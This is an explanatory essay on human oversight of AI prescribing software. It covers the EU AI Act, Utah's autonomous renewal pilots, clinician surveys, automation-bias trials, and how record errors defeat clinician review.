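In the United States, software can avoid device regulation partly because a clinician is able to check it. In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires human oversight of systems that the Act already classes as high-risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of this oversight as reducing the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias and disregard or override the output.

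Article 14 doesn't require a clinician to approve every recommendation. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between a radiologist who corrects one patient's report and a developer who watches for declining accuracy across many patients. Both kinds of oversight are useful. Someone who compared thousands of copied prescriptions with the originals could have spotted the wrong drug numbers at the VA, which a doctor with one patient could hardly have done.

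The requirement doesn't yet apply to medical devices. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Medical devices should fall in the later group, because the Act covers them as products that other EU laws already regulate.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

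In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions. To allow this, the state waived its rules that only licensed professionals may prescribe. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes pain medicines, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the software is supposed to handle that class alone.

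ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how Doctronic's chatbot renews prescriptions. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medicines and medical history, and looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it transfers the patient to a Doctronic doctor. In July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, though the company expected to automate them fully soon.

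TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results of the first five months as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

| What the software did | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65 wanted more information, such as a laboratory result |
| Passed the case to a physician (280) | 193 | 87 thought this overcautious |

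If the software had acted alone, about 65 patients in every 1,000 would have received a renewal for which a physician wanted more information first. Fewer than 65 would probably have come to harm, since many of the missing results would probably have been normal. The agreement rate is weak evidence that the other 655 renewals were safe, because the physicians judged them from the information that the software had gathered and could easily have missed a fact that it never collected. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

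The pilot began without requiring that the software have access to the patient's usual health record. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to add this requirement, and assessed the benefits relative to the information doctors usually have when they renew prescriptions. That comparison is fair, since a doctor working through a list of renewals between appointments may not read much of the record either, although she can look up a blood test if something worries her.

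A hypothetical patient, Mr. Ames, has taken lisinopril for his blood pressure for years, and the pharmacy database shows that he collects it regularly. Last week, a blood test at his clinic showed high potassium, which lisinopril can make worse, but nobody has told him. If asked, he will truthfully say that he knows of no problem. The potassium result should stop the renewal, but neither he nor the pharmacy database can provide it.

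The pilot fits awkwardly with the FDA's criteria. The guidance treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device, and software that replaces a professional's judgement fails the third criterion. Yet the FDA told Politico in January that the pilot fell outside its purview, according to Becker's. Doctronic's executives regard their software as practising medicine, which states regulate.

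Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the pilot because a prescription renewal can require a doctor to adjust the dose or look for side effects. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). In October, the state also allowed an app from Nolla Health to prescribe eight acne creams and gels. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, reviews those for the next 400 weekly after they go out, and then checks at least 10% each month.

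Such a check can detect a common fault but is likely to miss a rare one. Suppose the app writes 600 prescriptions in a month and three are unsuitable. A random 10% sample has about a 27% chance of including at least one of them. That risk may be acceptable for acne cream, where the likely harm is dry or red skin, but much less so for blood pressure drugs. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a third company, August AI, whose software will renew long-term medicines. At first, review will take place before each renewal, but in later phases it will take place only afterwards.

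### Several options or no recommendation

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan et al., 2026) proposes conditions for software that prescribes on its own. The software should act only when its confidence is above a threshold, and pass every other case to a clinician. Its confidence must be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are right. It must also record its reasoning for each decision, so that others can check it and assign responsibility.

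In an escalated case, the type of uncertainty would determine what the clinician sees. If several treatments would suit the patient and research doesn't clearly favour one, the uncertainty is aleatoric and the software would show the competing options. If the model was trained on too few similar patients, the uncertainty is epistemic and the software would show the patient's data without a recommendation, because a clinician might otherwise follow one that has no sound basis. LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that such a system would resemble closely supervised decision support more than an autonomous prescriber, and they regard that as the point of their argument.

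They tested the idea with an online survey of 136 US clinicians who can prescribe, three-quarters of them physicians. The clinicians read a description of each type of case, without the technical names, and chose what the software should display:

| Preferred display | Truly ambiguous case | Model out of its depth |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| No recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

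Participants' preferences shifted a lot between the two cases, but even in the case the model couldn't handle well, fewer than half wanted it to give no recommendation. Some wrote that they would like both displays.

Few respondents supported letting AI prescribe autonomously. The most popular use was renewing low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, which 23.5% supported, while no more than 5% supported autonomous prescribing of new drugs. About two-thirds would not allow AI to prescribe unless it passed low-confidence cases to a clinician. One respondent objected that "medical records are often incomplete or contain information that is not accurate/current".

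The survey measured opinions about hypothetical cases, so it can't show that either display leads to safer prescriptions. Most respondents came from one university hospital system, and clinicians who dislike AI may have been more likely to reply.

Neither display quite fits Mrs. Halloran, because the uncertainty is about whether she takes warfarin or apixaban. A doctor may know what to prescribe in either case, and a model may have been trained on thousands of patients taking each drug. A better display would show the two entries with their sources, the advice that follows from each, and the question that would establish which one is current.

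Calibration doesn't solve the problem of false entries either. A model could be well calibrated on accurate records and still be confidently wrong about a patient whose warfarin was entered under the number for metformin. Its confidence would be reasonable if the record were accurate.

The survey also asked who should bear responsibility if a prescription harmed a patient. When the software had escalated the case and the clinician had agreed with it, respondents gave the clinician slightly less responsibility if the AI's confidence had been high (0.16 points less on a scale from 0 to 5). LaRocco and colleagues infer that clinicians accept more responsibility when the software reports uncertainty. Respondents may also have partly excused a colleague for trusting the AI when its confidence was high, an attitude that could worsen automation bias.

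### Physicians who received wrong advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe the plan for a randomised trial of automation bias in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

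| | Correct advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include three cases in which both groups received correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points in reasoning would be about 23 points on the cases with incorrect advice. The physicians had training, enough time to think and no obligation to consult the AI, yet many were misled.

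The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none. Its errors were also easier to catch than errors caused by a faulty record. The facts in the written cases were right and only the advice was wrong, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch. When wrong advice comes from a wrong entry in the record, the two agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

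A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to make physicians more sceptical. It gave 72 AI-trained physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three language models. This group scored significantly higher than those who saw only the advice.

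A traffic light like this may help doctors spot bad reasoning, but it would be less useful for spotting bad data. If three models all read the family doctor's list, they will probably all approve advice that assumes Mrs. Halloran takes warfarin. A green light would then make the doctor less likely to ask her whether she does.

### Pointing out a conflict

Software can also influence a doctor without recommending anything. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), 25 physicians training in intensive care thought aloud as they planned treatment for four sepsis patients. For three of the patients, the physicians also saw some form of AI information, such as a risk score, a list of unusual features, or the treatments that similar patients had received.

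One patient had low blood pressure, which intravenous fluid can correct, but too much fluid is dangerous for a patient with a weak heart. The software flagged her history of heart valve disease as unusual, but her case notes mentioned that a recent heart ultrasound had found no current valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag looked for more evidence about her heart. They concluded that the valve disease had resolved and that she could tolerate more fluid. Six other physicians saw no AI information for this patient, and none of them chose to give more than one litre.

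This result is encouraging because the flag led physicians to investigate the old diagnosis rather than simply believe it. But the groups were tiny, and the study can't show that more fluid would have been better for her. The physicians also had the ultrasound result on the screen. If that result had been in another hospital's system, they might have concluded from the same flag that her heart was weak.

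Another patient's case suggests a risk in showing competing options. Of the 19 physicians whose AI information mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid from the body, 12 considered them and nine decided to give them. Only one of the six who saw no AI information considered them. Listing a treatment can therefore make doctors more likely to choose it, even when the software doesn't recommend it. Developers should be careful about which options they show for an ambiguous case and in what order.

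Physicians in the study often dealt with uncertainty by giving a small amount of treatment and watching what happened. For example, they might give a little fluid to see whether the blood pressure rose. Software that only reads the record can't gather new information this way.

### Whether the clinician knows more

Deferring to a clinician may achieve little if she sees only the record that the software reads. Even if she reasons better than the software, an inaccurate medication list can still lead her to the wrong drug. At VA, for example, a second clinician looking at the same list, which omitted prednisone, would probably have made the same mistake as the nurse practitioner.

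Clinicians can learn things that aren't in the record. They can ask Mrs. Halloran to read out the names on her boxes, examine her for bruises, or repeat the INR test. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives another example in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. When a patient renewing a prescription mentions a headache or a rash, a clinician can work out whether the drug is the cause.

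The number of errors a clinician catches depends on how she checks the software's recommendations. In an invented example, software recommends 1,000 renewals, of which 80 are wrong, 40 because of faulty reasoning and 40 because of errors in the record. A clinician who reads the same record catches 30 of the reasoning errors but only two of the record errors. If she also phones a patient, which takes five minutes, she has a 75% chance of discovering an error in that patient's record. The software can flag 200 records with blank, old or contradictory entries, including 32 of the 40 that are wrong.

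| What the clinician does | Reasoning errors caught | Record errors caught | Errors left | Time on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Reads the record | 30 | 2 | 48 | 0 |
| Reads it and phones every patient | 30 | 30 | 20 | 83 hours |
| Reads it and phones the 200 flagged patients | 30 | 24 | 26 | 17 hours |

Phoning only the flagged patients achieves most of the benefit in about a fifth of the time. This is the strongest argument for deferring to a clinician, but it depends on software that shows her which patients to phone. With only a "please review" message, she would get the results in the second row of the table, or those in the first row if she is tired.

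### When she can't find out more

Sometimes a clinician has no chance to check. If Mrs. Halloran arrives unconscious and bleeding, the doctor can't ask about her pills and may not have time to wait for every test. Leaving the decision to the doctor is still reasonable, since someone must weigh the risks, but it doesn't tell the doctor which blood thinner she takes. The software could help more by identifying any treatments that are safe whichever one it is.

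Patients may also be awake but unable to answer reliably. Staff could have phoned the spouse of the veteran who needed prednisone, but there may be nobody to phone for a patient with dementia who lives alone. Staff can repeat a blood test to settle that patient's potassium level, but they can't use a test to reliably reconstruct what a doctor told the patient last month.

Perhaps more often, the clinician could check but sees no reason to, as with the VA's wrong drug numbers. Phoning every patient just in case would take more time than most clinics have.

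A review can also come too late or give the reviewer too little information. If a physician checks prescriptions weekly, after they have gone out, a patient may already have taken the drug for several days. A doctor who reads only the chatbot's summary can't see a rash that the patient didn't mention. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. A hospital that asks one doctor to approve hundreds of recommendations a day would put that doctor in this position, even if its policy requires human control.

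Deferring to a clinician can also harm patients. The Utah Department of Commerce's launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), argues that failure to take medicines as prescribed accounts for a large share of preventable harm. Someone who waits a week for a doctor's approval may miss a week of blood pressure tablets. In the pilot's early results, physicians thought 31% of the cases passed to them didn't need a doctor, so a more cautious system could delay treatment for many patients with no benefit.

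For a low-risk drug with recent, consistent data, automatic renewal may therefore be better than waiting for a signature. When one fact is missing, the software could sometimes issue a short renewal while someone obtains it. Utah's agreement allows renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days, so a patient with an overdue blood test might get 30 days of tablets and an appointment for the test. That wouldn't be safe for Mr. Ames, whose potassium is already high. The software would need access to his clinic's results to distinguish his case from that of a patient who could safely wait for the test.
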